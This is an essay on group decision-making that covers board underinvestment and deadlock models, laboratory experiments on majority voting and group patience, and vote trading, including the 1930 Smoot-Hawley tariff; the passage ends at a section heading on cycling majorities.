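Few boards average their directors' probabilities, but voting can also cause underinvestment. In *Group-Managed Real Options* (2022), Garlappi, Giammarino and Lazrak study groups that vote on when to start a project and when to abandon it. The members learn nothing that changes their view of the odds.

An earlier draft, *Belief Polarization and Investment* (2019), explains the mechanism with a pessimist and an optimist who must both agree to any decision. Suppose a project brings in $3 million a year at first, and the company can abandon it at any time for $100 million. Under the draft's illustrative growth rates, interest rate and volatility, the pessimist would abandon the project when its income fell to about $1.7 million a year, while the optimist would wait until it fell below $1 million. Since abandonment needs both votes, the optimist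 decides when it happens.

The pessimist thinks the project would be worth about $113 million if he could choose when to abandon it, but only about $108 million if the optimist chooses. If it costs $110 million, he votes against it, though either director would go ahead if in sole charge. Both would gain if the optimist let the pessimist decide when to stop, since she would still value the project at about $159 million. But she cannot commit to voting his way later.

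Larger groups can have the same problem. Suppose a board has four directors, numbered from the most pessimistic to the most optimistic, and needs three votes to pass a motion. Directors 3 and 4 need director 2's vote to invest in a project, and directors 1 and 2 need director 3's vote to abandon it. Director 2 may therefore refuse to start a project that director 3 would continue for too long.

The draft treats investment as a one-time choice to invest or not. A board with an odd number of members then avoids this problem under simple majority rule, because its median member controls both votes. In the 2022 paper, the group also chooses when to invest, and no median member can represent it. The group invests later than one person would, and rejects some projects that a majority of its members would accept if each acted alone. This can happen in groups of any size, and stronger disagreement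 makes it worse. Giving one person, such as a chief executive, control of both decisions would prevent it.

The two models explain how reasonable directors could underinvest, but they don't measure how often this happens. Garlappi and colleagues suggest that their 2017 model might explain the links researchers have found between the diversity of decision makers and what companies do, but other explanations, such as different attitudes to risk, could fit the same findings.

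### Deadlock

Directors may even keep a chief executive whom they all want to replace. *Deadlock on the Board* (Donaldson, Malenko and Piacentino, 2019) gives an example with two directors. One represents an activist investor and hopes to appoint an outsider who will sell off assets, while the other hopes to promote someone from within. Both think that an available candidate would do better than the present chief executive. But each director would find a good chief executive harder to remove later, when his or her own favourite becomes available, so both vote to keep the bad one.

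In their model, the board votes at two dates on whether to replace its current policy with a single alternative. Every policy has a quality between 0 and 1, which all directors value, and each director gets an extra benefit, b, from policies of a favourite type. No majority shares a favourite type. At the second date, the board has no later votes to consider, so it chooses the higher-quality policy.

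Now suppose that at the earlier vote the current policy has a quality of 0.2 and the alternative 0.6, and that neither is the favourite type of the directors whose votes decide the matter. All qualities are equally likely for the next alternative, so it has an 80 per cent chance of beating the current policy but only a 40 per cent chance of beating the better one. Keeping the bad policy doubles a director's chance of getting a favourite through if one comes up. The board keeps it if

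p × b ≥ 1/δ + (v₀ + v₁)/2,

where p is the chance that the next alternative is a given director's favourite type, δ is the importance of the second period relative to the first, and v₀ and v₁ are the qualities of the current policy and the alternative.

This condition is hard to meet. With three directors, p cannot exceed one-third. If both periods matter equally, b must then be more than 3, over three times the difference between the best and worst possible policies. Deadlock is more plausible if the second period represents many years, or if directors care intensely about something other than the company's performance. Directors who expect to leave soon have less reason to block a good policy. A board whose majority shares one favourite type has no reason to block one, although it may choose worse policies of that type.

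There is better evidence for deadlock than for this explanation of it. Donaldson and colleagues cite a 2014 survey in which 67 per cent of directors said their board had been unable to decide some issues, and 30 per cent said they had met a dispute that threatened the company's survival. In 2017, Uber went several months without a chief executive while its board argued over candidates. Bloomberg reported a claim that Travis Kalanick, a director and the previous chief executive, would prefer a weak successor because this would improve his own chance of returning. This is the motive in the model, but the claim is speculation about one director.

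Donaldson and colleagues also cite studies that found more persistent policies at companies with diverse boards, and fewer divestitures and reorganisations where directors had varied professional backgrounds. Ordinary disagreement or spite could produce the same pattern. Their model predicts, more specifically, that diversity should cause more deadlock when directors expect to stay longer and the decision has longer-lasting effects. They suggest testing the model's predictions about individual votes with records from China, where companies must disclose independent directors' dissent, but they do not run the test.

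## Experiments with voting groups

Laboratory experiments can show where majority votes actually lead, which McKelvey's theorem does not establish. A member who is paid according to the outcome and wants only money has complete and transitive preferences. Any inconsistency in the group's choices must therefore come from the voting, mistakes, or something the members care about besides money.

### Choosing a point on a plane

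Fiorina and Plott (1978), in *Committee Decisions under Majority Rule*, asked groups of five to choose a point on a blackboard. Each member had an ideal point and earned more the closer the group's choice came to it. Any member could propose a new point, which replaced the current one if a majority voted for it. The session ended when a majority voted to adjourn. In one series of sessions, the ideal points met Plott's symmetry condition, so one member's ideal point could beat every other point in a majority vote. In another series, the experimenters moved that ideal point slightly, so every point could be beaten by some other point.

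Groups that had an unbeaten point ended at or near it. The other groups ended surprisingly close to the same place, although on a loose reading of the chaos theorems they should have scattered across the blackboard. Fiorina and Plott tested 16 theories against their results and rejected 12. They wrote that the pattern of results "does not explode", and wondered whether an undiscovered theory explained it.

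*Stopping rules for majority voting* (Dougherty, Kisaalita and colleagues, 2018) repeated both designs on computers with 245 people in 49 groups, and did not let them talk to each other. Voting started about 167 units from the unbeaten point. When a majority decided when to stop, the groups that had an unbeaten point finished an average of 7.7 units from it. In the other version, one ideal point was moved 15 units, and the groups finished 16.1 units from the same spot. So a small change in preferences led to a small change in the results, even though it removed the majority's stable choice.

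The groups did not always take a direct route. One moved from (30, 70) to (51, 87) and straight back. The group had compared the same two points twice with opposite results, so at least one member had changed sides, though nobody's payoffs had changed. This reversal was not a majority cycle, which needs at least three options.

Bianco, Kam and colleagues (2017), in *The uncovered set and its applications*, propose the uncovered set as the theory Fiorina and Plott were looking for. Each point in this set beats every other point, either directly or by beating a third point that beats it. To find the set, they lay a grid over the plane, use a computer to check which grid points others cover, and repeat the search on a finer grid. In Fiorina and Plott's series without an unbeaten point, 12 of the 15 groups chose points inside the uncovered set and one narrowly missed it.

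They also ran 103 sessions of their own, with two arrangements of ideal points for each size of group. The groups of five exchanged anonymous messages by computer. The groups of 35 voted on paper and could communicate little or not at all.

| Arrangement | Sessions | Ended inside the uncovered set | Ended inside it or within one grid unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five members, first arrangement | 28 | 28 | 28 |
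| Five members, second arrangement | 28 | 17 | 21 |
| 35 members, first arrangement | 25 | 10 | 16 |
| 35 members, second arrangement | 22 | 10 | 13 |

The second row is better evidence than the perfect score in the first, where the uncovered set made up 64 per cent of the Pareto set. Moving one member's ideal point had shrunk the uncovered set to 18 per cent of the Pareto set, so only about five of the 28 groups would have landed in it if they had chosen points in the Pareto set at random.

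Bianco, Lynch and colleagues (2008), in *The Constrained Instability of Majority Rule*, describe the outcomes as overwhelmingly in or near the uncovered set. For the large groups, this is true only if near misses count, because fewer than half ended inside the set. But the outcomes moved with the set when preferences changed. The 35 members formed two clusters, like parties in a legislature. The second arrangement of preferences moved a few members to the other cluster, which gave it the majority. The same kind of switch would change the direction of Miller's polarised chamber.

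Neither result shows that these committees were coherent agents. Committees with identical sets of preferences chose different points, whereas one person with a fixed ideal point would choose the same point every time. An observer who knew everyone's preferences could predict the region where a committee's choice would fall, but not the exact point.

### Foresight or fairness

The theoretical case for the uncovered set assumes that members look ahead, but Dougherty and colleagues' results cast doubt on how much they do. In 17 of their groups, voting ended after 15 minutes. In each round, the computer picked a random member, who could take as long as he or she liked to make a proposal. A first proposer who looked ahead would wait until time had almost run out and then propose his or her own ideal point, because a majority would prefer it to the distant starting point.

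Only one member tried this, and the others voted the proposal down. Two of those who rejected it gave up at least 32 points each, worth about 58 cents. One of them wrote that letting the proposer win was "utterly repulsive to me". Punishing someone is easy when it costs so little, and legislators with more at stake might have accepted the offer.

In *Prosociality in Majority Decisions*, Sauermann (2021) varied how fair the available outcomes were while keeping the uncovered set in the same place. The results strongly supported the view that members care about one another's payoffs as well as their own. Points near the middle of a group often give its members similar payoffs, so the earlier results attributed to the uncovered set may have come partly from a preference for fairness.

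Attraction to the middle explains only part of the results. Bianco and colleagues divided the plane into quarters around the strong point, which is the point that the fewest other points can beat. If groups had aimed for the strong point and missed at random, each quarter would have contained about 25 per cent of the outcomes. Instead, the quarters that held more of the uncovered set also held more of the outcomes.

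The distinction matters for predicting a group's behaviour. Members' foresight should limit what the group chooses even if they dislike each other, but a shared sense of fairness might disappear when the membership changes or when members cannot see who is losing.

A committee that meets repeatedly may move away from even a stable choice. In *Committee Decisions under Majority Rule Revisited* (2016), Sauermann used two of Fiorina and Plott's arrangements but had each committee make many decisions with the same preferences. Committees with an unbeaten point drifted away from it over the course of the experiment and behaved no differently from committees without one. A single person would have no reason to drift, but committee members might, because they can take turns getting what they want. The drift alone does not prove that they did.

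### Control of the agenda

In the experiments described so far, every member could make proposals, so nobody could lead the group along the path in McKelvey's theorem. *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (Plott and Levine, 1978) describes a case in which somebody could. Plott and Levine belonged to a large flying club that was about to choose its fleet of aircraft by majority vote at a single meeting. Earlier discussions had reduced hundreds of thousands of possible fleets to a few hundred, and members had strong, conflicting opinions about them. Plott and Levine had their own preferences and designed the order of voting. They then repeated the test in the laboratory.

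A club with hundreds of possible fleets has to vote on groups of them, for instance by deciding the fleet's size before its composition. Voting on groups gives an agenda setter an opportunity that head-to-head votes between fleets do not. Suppose nine members are choosing among one small fleet, S, and two large ones, L and M.

| Number of members | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
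| 4 | S | L | M |
| 3 | L | S | M |
| 2 | M | S | L |

The small fleet (S) is the Condorcet winner, since it beats L by 6 to 3 and M by 7 to 2. If members vote sincerely, it wins any series of head-to-head votes. But if the first vote is on whether the fleet should be small or large, and members vote for the size of their favourite, "large" wins by 5 to 4. L then beats M. The two members who like M best could have made S win by voting for a small fleet, but only if they had foreseen that L would win the second vote.

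Plott and Levine concluded that, in some range of circumstances, a person can control a group's decision by controlling only the agenda. They did not claim to know how wide that range is or exactly how the influence works. The club's meeting alone could not have established this, because the same members could not vote again under a different agenda. The laboratory version is more informative because the experimenter knows the members' preferences and can compare the group's decision with them.

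### A chair who can end the voting

A real chair can also respond to events as they happen. In 16 of Dougherty and colleagues' groups, only the member whose ideal point was farthest from the unbeaten point could end the voting. The instructions never called this member a chair, so that the others would not defer to the title. The table gives averages for the groups that had an unbeaten point.

| Who ends the voting | Distance from the unbeaten point | Distance from the chair's ideal point | Rounds of voting |
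|---|---|---|---|
| A majority | 7.7 | 134.9 | 7.8 |
| The clock, after 15 minutes | 22.6 | 131.7 | 11.7 |
| The chair | 52.7 | 80.0 | 32 |

The rows for a majority and the clock include the member who would have been chair, but without the chair's special power. The group that rejected the late proposal never left the starting point. Without that group, the second row's distance from the unbeaten point would be 4.4.

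Chairs clearly benefited from the power to stop the voting. In theory, a chair can keep the voting open until no other point would suit both her and a majority better. When there was an unbeaten point, the groups should therefore have ended on the line between it and the chair's ideal point, and they finished an average of 8.4 units from that line. When there was none, the chair should have got exactly her ideal point, but the groups finished an average of 108 units from it. Their chairs did worse than chairs of groups with an unbeaten point, who should have had less power.

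Chairs who held out for longer did not get more. One kept the voting going for 98 rounds. Another got the group in the first round to accept a point she liked, but she continued for 60 rounds in all. The group moved back towards the other members' positions in the second round and stayed there. The experimenters had to end four of the sessions.

These chairs had much less power than the agenda setter in Ali and colleagues' theorem, who makes every proposal in a process with a known last round. In the laboratory, the chair was no more likely than anyone else to be the proposer, and the other members faced no deadline, so the experiment does not test the theorem. It shows that even one procedural privilege can move a majority's decision much closer to what one member wants, and that a member who uses the privilege badly can lose much of the benefit.

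### Groups that plan ahead

Jackson and Yariv (2014), in *Present Bias and Collective Dynamic Choice in the Lab*, tested consistency over time by asking individuals to act as planners and choose a single stream of benefits for a group whose members differed in patience. Three quarters of the planners were present-biased and fewer than 2 per cent were time-consistent, as one would expect from the theorem on averaging different discount factors. About a third chose as if they were adding up the members' utilities, while the rest also seemed to care how the benefits were distributed.

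Groups that voted on their own payments behaved very differently. For *Patience and Time Consistency in Collective Decisions* (2013), Denant-Boemont, Diecidue and l'Haridon invited 60 people in Rennes to three sessions, four weeks apart. In each session, participants stated what payment on an early date they would value as much as €100 four or eight weeks later. They also answered similar questions in fixed groups of five, with €500 to share equally. Before each group decision, members took four straw polls and saw one another's answers without names. They then voted, and the median answer became the group's.

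The experimenters counted an answer as patient if it was the full later amount, since the respondent would then give up nothing to have the money sooner. Individuals gave this answer in 42 per cent of their decisions and groups in 81 per cent. Ten of the twelve groups were patient in at least four of six decisions.

Denant-Boemont and colleagues tested time consistency by comparing answers given four weeks in advance with answers to the same choice once the early date had arrived. The groups' answers differed by less than 1 per cent on average. The individuals' answers differed by 2 per cent in one comparison, which could have been chance, and by about 3 per cent in the other, where they had become more patient than they had planned to be, the opposite of present bias.

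The straw polls seem to have changed what people voted for. In 54 per cent of cases, a participant's group was more patient than the participant had been when choosing alone, and in only 8 per cent it was less patient. When exactly two of the five members gave the patient answer in the first poll, the group still chose it 36 per cent of the time. The published version, *Patience and time consistency in collective decisions* (2016), adds evidence that neither repeating the choices nor deciding for other people explains the result.

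### Why the two results differ

Jackson and Yariv's planners had to weigh the interests of patient and impatient people against each other. The groups in Rennes mostly avoided this problem by converging on the patient answer. A group that always asks for the full €500 will be consistent over time, whatever its members would have done alone. Of the patient individuals, 78 per cent got their way in most group decisions, but none of the impatient ones did. This resembles the theorem's exception, in which a group stays consistent by following one member's preferences, although here the patient members prevailed by persuasion or example, not through any special authority.

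Another difference is that the planners chose streams of benefits, whereas the groups in Rennes compared single payments, for which the theorem does not rule out a consistent compromise. The median vote could not produce a cycle either, because each decision was about one number. Groups would face a harder test if they had to choose between budgets that moved money among several years, as in the three-member example of a majority cycle.

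Denant-Boemont and colleagues also simulated a planner who combined the members' individual answers, using the nine groups with complete records. The planner was inconsistent in one of two comparisons, by about 4 per cent. The researchers regard this as a replication of Jackson and Yariv's finding. But the planner had become more patient over time, so the result confirms that averaging can be inconsistent, not that it leads to present bias.

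### Pairs of health workers

People may also behave differently when they are deciding about work. Chaudhry and Hussain (2024), in *Fickle groups*, studied 425 female community health workers in Pakistan, who had to visit households to collect data on family planning. The workers divided their visits between a day one week ahead and a day two weeks ahead, both alone and in randomly formed pairs. A week later, just before starting work, they made the same choice again. They did this at 15 exchange rates, with each visit on the earlier day reducing the number on the later day by between 0.4 and 1.8. The experimenters carried out one of each worker's 30 decisions, so the workers had a reason to answer truthfully.

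On the day itself, individuals assigned it about 9 per cent fewer visits than they had a week earlier, and pairs assigned it about 13 per cent fewer. The more present-biased member influenced the pair's bias most, but the bias was also related to how much the two differed in patience and bargaining power.

This is closer to the theoretical prediction, since differences in patience made the group less consistent than its members. Chaudhry and Hussain say that their result contradicts earlier studies and think effort is a better measure than money. People's choices about money may depend on whether they can borrow and whether they trust the experimenter to pay later, which have little to do with patience. In Rennes, the French treasury guaranteed the payments, and even the earliest arrived a day after the decision. This delay removed much of what might have tempted people to depart from their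 plans, whereas the health workers had to start their visits the same day.

The decision procedures differed too. A pair has no median member and no majority when its members disagree, so they have to bargain. In Rennes, an impatient member could see the others moving towards the patient answer, and had little to gain by resisting. Nobody has yet given these health workers straw polls and a median vote to separate the effect of the procedure from that of the task.

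### Groups compared with individuals

Individuals are less consistent than the theorems assume, so comparing groups with them sets a lower standard. Denant-Boemont and colleagues cite one experiment in which 48 per cent of participants were time-consistent and another in which 65 per cent were not. A group can therefore depart from its plans fairly often and still be as consistent as an ordinary person.

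They also cite research, including a 2012 review by Gary Charness and Matthias Sutter, that found groups more likely than individuals to make rational choices. Charness and Sutter suggest that someone who fails to save for retirement might do better by deciding with others. Some of this research used strategic games or problems in probability and reasoning. In such problems, a member who finds the right answer may be able to show the others why it is right.

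Better reasoning does not resolve a conflict of interests. The members of Fiorina and Plott's committees could all understand the payoffs perfectly and still want different points. The finding is more relevant to boards whose directors care only about the company's finances, which Bar-Hillel and Margalit treat as an exception, because discussion can help these directors correct a mistaken estimate.

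The evidence on patience is mixed even when the task involves money. Denant-Boemont and colleagues cite studies in which couples, and groups of three to seven people, were more patient than their members were alone. One found that groups deciding unanimously were more patient than groups deciding by majority. But in two of the studies of couples, joint choices changed when both payments were delayed by the same amount. So groups can be more patient than individuals without having the constant discount factor that would make their choices easy to predict.

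### Small groups, short horizons and payoffs set by the experimenter

Most of these groups had two or five members. Miller's simulations suggest that outcomes should usually be easier to predict in larger groups, because the yolk tends to shrink as groups grow. But Bianco and colleagues' groups of 35 ended inside the uncovered set less often than their groups of five. The large groups also communicated less, so size may not explain the difference.

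Small payoffs are a particular problem because members lose little money by acting out of spite or fairness. Fiorina and Plott found that results differed considerably between high and low stakes. Participants in Dougherty and colleagues' experiment could earn at most $18 from the voting, plus a $5 fee. Experimenters who pay people according to a formula also assume that they want only the money, but the results on fairness suggest that people often want other things too.

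The longest experiment on patience lasted eight weeks, whereas a board may need ten years to carry out a plan. Denant-Boemont and colleagues acknowledge that people who sign up for three sessions may be unusually good at keeping to a schedule. Their groups also kept the same members throughout, apart from a few absences, so the experiment could not test whether a new majority would follow a plan made by an earlier one.

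Chaudhry and Hussain paired people at random so that they could not choose partners with similar preferences. This makes it easier to identify what causes present bias in a group. But spouses choose each other and boards choose their members, and people's preferences may become more alike the longer they know each other. Results from random pairs could therefore overstate how inconsistent established groups are.

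## Vote trading that leaves every member worse off

The committees in these experiments made one decision at a time. A legislature decides hundreds of questions in a session, so members can trade votes, or logroll, by voting for a colleague's bill in return for support on another. Vote trading can lead a group to a Pareto-dominated outcome even if nobody controls the agenda and every trade benefits both partners.

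### Three deals among three members

Suppose three members each have two projects planned for their districts. Each project is worth 5 to its sponsor and costs each of the other members 3. If the members vote on the projects separately, all six fail two to one.

Members 1 and 2 can both do better if each votes for one of the other's projects. Both projects then pass, and each partner gains 5 from their own project and pays 3 for the other's. Member 3 pays 3 for each project. The other two pairs can then make the same kind of deal with the remaining projects.

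| Deals made so far | Member 1 | Member 2 | Member 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 with 2 | +2 | +2 | −6 |
| 1 with 2, 1 with 3 | +4 | −4 | −4 |
| All three pairs | −2 | −2 | −2 |

After the third deal, all six projects have passed. Each member has received 10 and paid 12, a net of −2, and would have preferred no projects. But no pair wants to cancel its deal alone. If members 2 and 3 did so, each would fall from −2 to −4, and only member 1 would benefit. A member who refuses every deal from the start while the other two trade ends up with −6.

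Riker and Brams (1973) discovered this problem in *The Paradox of Vote Trading*. In their own example, the trades defeat good proposals instead of passing bad ones. Without trading, six proposals would all pass and each of the three members would gain 2. After three trades, all six fail and the members gain nothing. Riker and Brams thought occasional trading probably benefits society and that the danger comes when everyone trades systematically.

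### Tullock's case for trading

Riker and Brams were responding to Buchanan and Tullock, who had taken a more favourable view of vote trading in 1962. A majority vote gives a mild objection the same weight as a strong wish, and trading lets members give up influence on issues they care little about to gain it on issues they care a lot about. If each project in the example were worth 7 to its sponsor instead of 5, all six would still fail in separate votes, even though each would do more good than harm. The same three deals would leave every member 2 better off.

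The partners to a deal gain whenever a project is worth more than 3 to its sponsor, because they ignore the cost to the third member. Such deals benefit the group as a whole when the project is worth more than 6, but harm it when the project is worth between 3 and 6.

A similar gap exists in larger bodies. If 51 members of a 101-member legislature agree to pass one project each, each of them pays for 50 projects besides their own. The coalition gains if a project is worth more than 50 times what it costs each other member, but the legislature as a whole gains only if it is worth more than 100 times that cost.

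### Vote trading and majority cycles

Tullock also thought that trading would overcome the difficulties Condorcet had found in majority voting. According to *Does Vote Trading Improve Welfare?* (Casella and Macé, 2020), he claimed that trading will lead to the Condorcet winner if there is one, and that if there is none and trading is normal, "the problem of the cyclical majority vanishes".

Rolla Edward Park undermined the first claim in 1967. He assumed that preferences are separable, so a member's opinion of one project does not depend on which others pass. Any package that goes against the majority on a project then loses to the same package with that decision reversed. Therefore, if there is a Condorcet winner, it is the outcome of voting on each project separately without trades, and trading can at best return the group to that outcome.

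The second claim has a similar problem, because a deal that a majority supports is evidence of a cycle. In the three-member example, members 1 and 2 prefer their deal to having no projects. But members 2 and 3 would then prefer to drop member 1's project, and members 1 and 3 would then prefer to drop member 2's, which leaves no projects again.

Peter Bernholz and Thomas Schwartz developed this argument in the 1970s. It requires separable preferences and a majority that prefers the traded package to the outcome without trading. If the group reverses the traded decisions one at a time, a majority supports each reversal, but the last one restores the outcome without trading, which a majority liked less than the package, so majority preferences form a cycle. In *Vote Trading and the Voting Paradox* (1975), Koehler went further and argued that the conditions for vote trading and for a majority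 cycle are logically equivalent.

Vote trading implies a voting cycle only when the traders form a majority. In a committee of three, any two traders are a majority. In a committee of five they are not, so they may gain from a trade that most members dislike, even if there is a Condorcet winner.

### Whether the trading comes to an end

Each trade changes which votes are decisive and can create a reason for another, so Riker and Brams suspected that trading might continue forever unless something restricted it. Casella and Palfrey (2018), in *Trading Votes for Votes*, show that trading can stop without such a restriction. They treat votes as paper ballots, each marked with the name of a proposal, that members can exchange before the count. Members trade if everyone involved would be better off were the vote held immediately afterward, and they do not consider later trades. A distribution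 of ballots is stable when no such trade remains.

Casella and Palfrey prove that if preferences are separable, some sequence of trades always leads to a stable distribution of ballots. If only pairs can trade, and they exchange only as many ballots as they need to change the results, every sequence leads to one. In the simplest case, each trader gives up a ballot on one proposal for a ballot on another that he or she cares about more. The number of ballots is fixed, so these trades must eventually stop.

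A stable outcome can still leave every member worse off. If only pairs can trade, the result in which all six projects pass is stable. If all three members can trade together, they can swap their ballots back and each gain 2. More generally, when the whole group can trade jointly, no stable outcome is Pareto-dominated. But swapping everything back makes the first deal attractive again, so the group could keep repeating the same trades. The theorem guarantees only that some other sequence of trades would end.

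A stable outcome is also not always the one most members want. With three members or two proposals, trading leads to the Condorcet winner (the combination of results that a majority prefers to each alternative) whenever one exists, but in larger cases it may not. In one of Casella and Palfrey's examples, a committee of five votes on three proposals, and a majority prefers passing all three to any other combination. After three trades, only one proposal passes and nobody can arrange another trade.

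Foresight doesn't solve the problem. Casella and Macé describe a later version of the model in which members trade only if they prefer the final result of the whole series of trades. A stable distribution of votes may then not exist. If trading reaches one, the outcome cannot be the Condorcet winner, because that is the outcome members had before trading, and nobody would join a series of trades that led back to it.

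Legislators usually trade promises rather than ballots, and promises are easier to break. Once member 1 has voted for member 2's project, member 2 would gain by voting against member 1's. Casella and Macé cite a model by Clifford Carrubba and Craig Volden in which members keep such promises because they would lose support for their own future projects if they broke one. A legislature whose members expect to work together for years can therefore sustain deals that benefit everyone, and presumably harmful ones too.

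### Trading votes in the laboratory

In a companion paper, Casella and Palfrey (2017) tested the model on 85 students in committees of five. Each student began with one vote on each of two or three proposals. A screen showed everyone's payoffs and what the result would be if they voted immediately. Students could offer a vote on one proposal in exchange for a vote on another, and could turn down a particular partner after seeing what the trade would do. Trading lasted two or three minutes, with extra time after each trade.

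| | Two proposals | Three proposals, first set of payoffs | Three proposals, second set of payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of trades | 2.25 | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| Final distributions that were stable | 76% | 64% | 64% |
| Trades that would benefit both partners in an immediate vote | 17% | 26% | 18% |
| The same figure if trading were random | 3% | 1% | 1% |

Most committees stopped at a stable distribution of votes, and more than 80 per cent stopped there or one trade away. On average, students also ended up with more votes on the proposals where the model predicted they would acquire them, and fewer where it predicted they would give them away.

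But most individual trades did not follow the model. More than 40 per cent changed neither partner's payoff. Students often collected extra votes on a proposal that mattered to them even when those votes did not change the result, perhaps as insurance against later trades by others. They showed little sign of planning several trades ahead. At most about 6 per cent of trades left both partners better off at the end of the round than if the vote had been held just before they traded.

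This caution seems to have protected the committees from some of the harm trading can do. A student who adds votes to a majority that is already winning makes it harder for anyone else to overturn the result. For the first set of three proposals, the model predicted an outcome that a majority liked less than the result without trading, but the result without trading was still the most common outcome, as it was in the other two versions.

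The experiment used committees of strangers who traded for three minutes, so it is a weak guide to legislatures, where members bargain for months and party leaders can arrange deals among dozens of people. It provides better evidence about when trading stops than about how much harm trading does.

### Other ways to combine or exchange votes

An agenda setter can put unrelated projects in the same bill, so they can pass together without any deal between members. Casella and Macé describe a theorem by Odilon Câmara and Jon Eguia on how a setter can exploit this. Suppose each of three projects benefits a different member by 3 and leaves each of the other two 2 worse off. All three fail, whether members vote on them separately or as a single package. The setter divides each project in half and writes three bills, one for each pair of projects, containing half of each. Two members gain 0.5 from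 each bill and the third loses 2, so all three bills pass, leaving every member 1 worse off overall.

When members can buy votes with money, there may be no price at which supply equals demand. *Competitive Equilibrium in Markets for Votes* (Casella, Llorente-Saguer and Palfrey, 2012) gives an example in which a proposal is worth 12 to Ann and 10 to Alex but would cost Bob 30. If Bob bought both of their votes for 13 each, all three would be better off. But he needs only one more vote for a majority, and once he has it the other is worthless. At any positive price, the person left with the worthless vote wants to sell it and nobody wants to buy it. At a price of zero, people want more votes than are available.

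Casella and Macé conclude that vote trading and vote markets are typically inefficient, and that they reliably improve on ordinary majority voting only under strong assumptions. They see more promise in letting members shift their own votes from one decision to another. Members could then save votes for the issues that matter most to them, which is the advantage Tullock saw in trading, without making deals.

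### The tariff of 1930

The best-known historical case is the United States Tariff Act of 1930, usually called Smoot-Hawley after its sponsors, Senator Reed Smoot and Representative Willis Hawley. Irwin's *The Hawley-Smoot Tariff and the Great Depression, 1928–1932* (2017) follows the bill through Congress. President Herbert Hoover had asked for higher duties on farm products and limited changes elsewhere. The bill the House passed in May 1929 raised 845 rates, cut 82 and increased duties on manufactured goods as much as on farm goods.

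In the Senate, Democrats and rebellious Republicans from farming states joined forces that autumn and cut many industrial duties back to their 1922 levels. Smoot then offered to let this coalition write the bill. Its leaders declined. They all opposed the existing proposals but had no common position on what should replace them.

Early in 1930 the Senate voted to reduce the proposed duty on raw sugar to $1.75 per hundredweight. On 5 March, after a procedural step let senators vote again on questions they had just decided, it raised the duty to $2.50. It also reversed earlier votes on cement and softwood lumber. Irwin attributes the reversals to a new coalition of senators who traded votes on unrelated goods. Senator David Walsh, a Massachusetts Democrat, told the Senate that colleagues had privately admitted trading votes.

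The final bill passed the Senate by 44 votes to 42. Five Democrats supported it, and Irwin links their votes to sugar in Louisiana, wool in Wyoming and fruit in Florida. The economist Anthony O'Brien finds a similar pattern in the House, where ten of the 15 Democrats who voted for it came from Louisiana or Florida and represented citrus or sugar interests.

### Evidence from the Senate's roll calls

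Accusations from the losing side are not strong evidence of a trade, and some senators may have changed their minds because the economy was getting worse. In *Log-Rolling and Economic Interests in the Passage of the Smoot-Hawley Tariff* (1996), Irwin and Randall Kroszner looked for firmer evidence in Senate votes on the duties for sugar, lumber, cement, glass and petroleum. They estimated how far a state's producers influenced its senators, then looked for coalitions of senators whose states had no common interest in the goods. A trade could explain why, for example, a senator from a lumber state with no sugar industry voted for a higher sugar duty.

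They found that producers had a significant influence in four of the five cases and that coalitions of this kind had succeeded in raising duties. This supports the account of the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider, who wrote in 1935 that members of Congress had practised "reciprocal noninterference", each leaving the others' favoured industries alone. This requires no explicit bargain. If every member expects the same tolerance in return, the effect can be much like that of the three deals in the example.

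Dye and Sicotte (2005), in *The Institutional Determinants of the Smoot-Hawley Tariff*, review two studies that instead explain the votes mainly by party. One covers the House votes on the whole bill, and the other covers eleven Senate amendments and the final Senate vote. Dye and Sicotte argue that the studies covered different stages of the process. A vote on the whole bill combines thousands of duties, so it can follow party lines even if particular industries influenced the amendments. They also point out that Irwin and Kroszner chose the five goods that senators had named in their accusations, which made them more likely to find trading.

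The roll calls are therefore fairly good evidence that senators with unrelated interests supported one another on these duties. They cannot show whether the senators did so because they had made promises, were following Smoot's leadership or simply believed in protection. They are also weak evidence of how many of the other duties depended on trades.

The evidence that members traded votes on the 1930 tariff is much better than the evidence that the tariff left everyone worse off. Three economists at the University of Wisconsin calculated that the new sugar duty would raise the public's cost of protection from $289 million to $384 million a year, but sugar growers gained from it. To show that the result matched the three-member example, a historian would have to add up the effects of all the duties on each state or district and find that every one had lost.

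### Delegation to the president

Irwin notes that Congress last set the entire tariff schedule in 1930. Hoover had hoped to keep logrolling out of tariffs by letting the president adjust rates on the advice of an expert commission, and the 1930 Act gave him a version of this power. Congress went much further in the Reciprocal Trade Agreements Act of 1934, which let the president change existing duties by up to half in agreements with other countries, without asking Congress to approve each agreement. One of its main advocates was the secretary of state, Cordell Hull, who had criticised logrolling in his report opposing the original House bill for the 1930 Act.

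This gave members fewer opportunities to trade votes, because a senator could no longer exchange a vote on lumber for one on sugar if neither duty came to a vote. It also gave exporters a stronger reason to support lower American duties, since a cut could now secure lower duties abroad. A president also has more reason than a single senator to consider costs that fall on other states, because he needs support from across the country.

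Someone who cared equally about all three members in the example would reject all six projects and leave each member at 0. If the members expected to end up at −2 by trading, they would all vote to give that person control. Two members who expected to be the only pair trading would refuse, because each could gain 2. Members therefore agree to delegate more easily when they have seen trading spread to everyone, as many people believed it had in 1930.

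American duties fell after 1934, but this does not prove that delegation was the cause. The Democrats had taken control of both Congress and the presidency, and the Depression had changed opinions about trade. Delegation also makes policy depend on the president's aims. Congress first granted the authority for only three years and had to keep renewing it.

### Outcomes that nobody was aiming at

The three-member committee's approval of six projects does not show that it had the goal of building things, since each member opposed four of the six and all three would vote against the six as a package. List's argument for group agency rests on the need to ascribe goals to a group to explain what it does. It does not support ascribing this goal, because the members' separate aims and deals explain the result completely. An observer who treated construction as the committee's goal would also wrongly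 predict that the package would pass.

The tariff is a less extreme case because Congress voted on the whole bill, and the 44 senators who supported it were at least willing to accept it in place of the existing law. But that majority had not set out to produce this set of duties. Hoover had asked for a limited revision to help farmers. The House committee's majority had said average duties would not change materially, although the Tariff Commission calculated that the House bill would raise them from 34.6 to 43.1 per cent. Someone who took the Republicans' commitment to protection as Congress's goal could have predicted that duties would rise, but knowing which senators needed one another's votes was more useful for predicting the duty on sugar.

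## Ballots and opinion surveys: how often majorities cycle

Agenda setters and vote traders cause most of their harm when majority preferences form a cycle, which violates transitivity. Researchers can count these violations using ranked ballots and opinion surveys. They have found very few in elections, far fewer than the usual probability models predict.

### What random preferences predict

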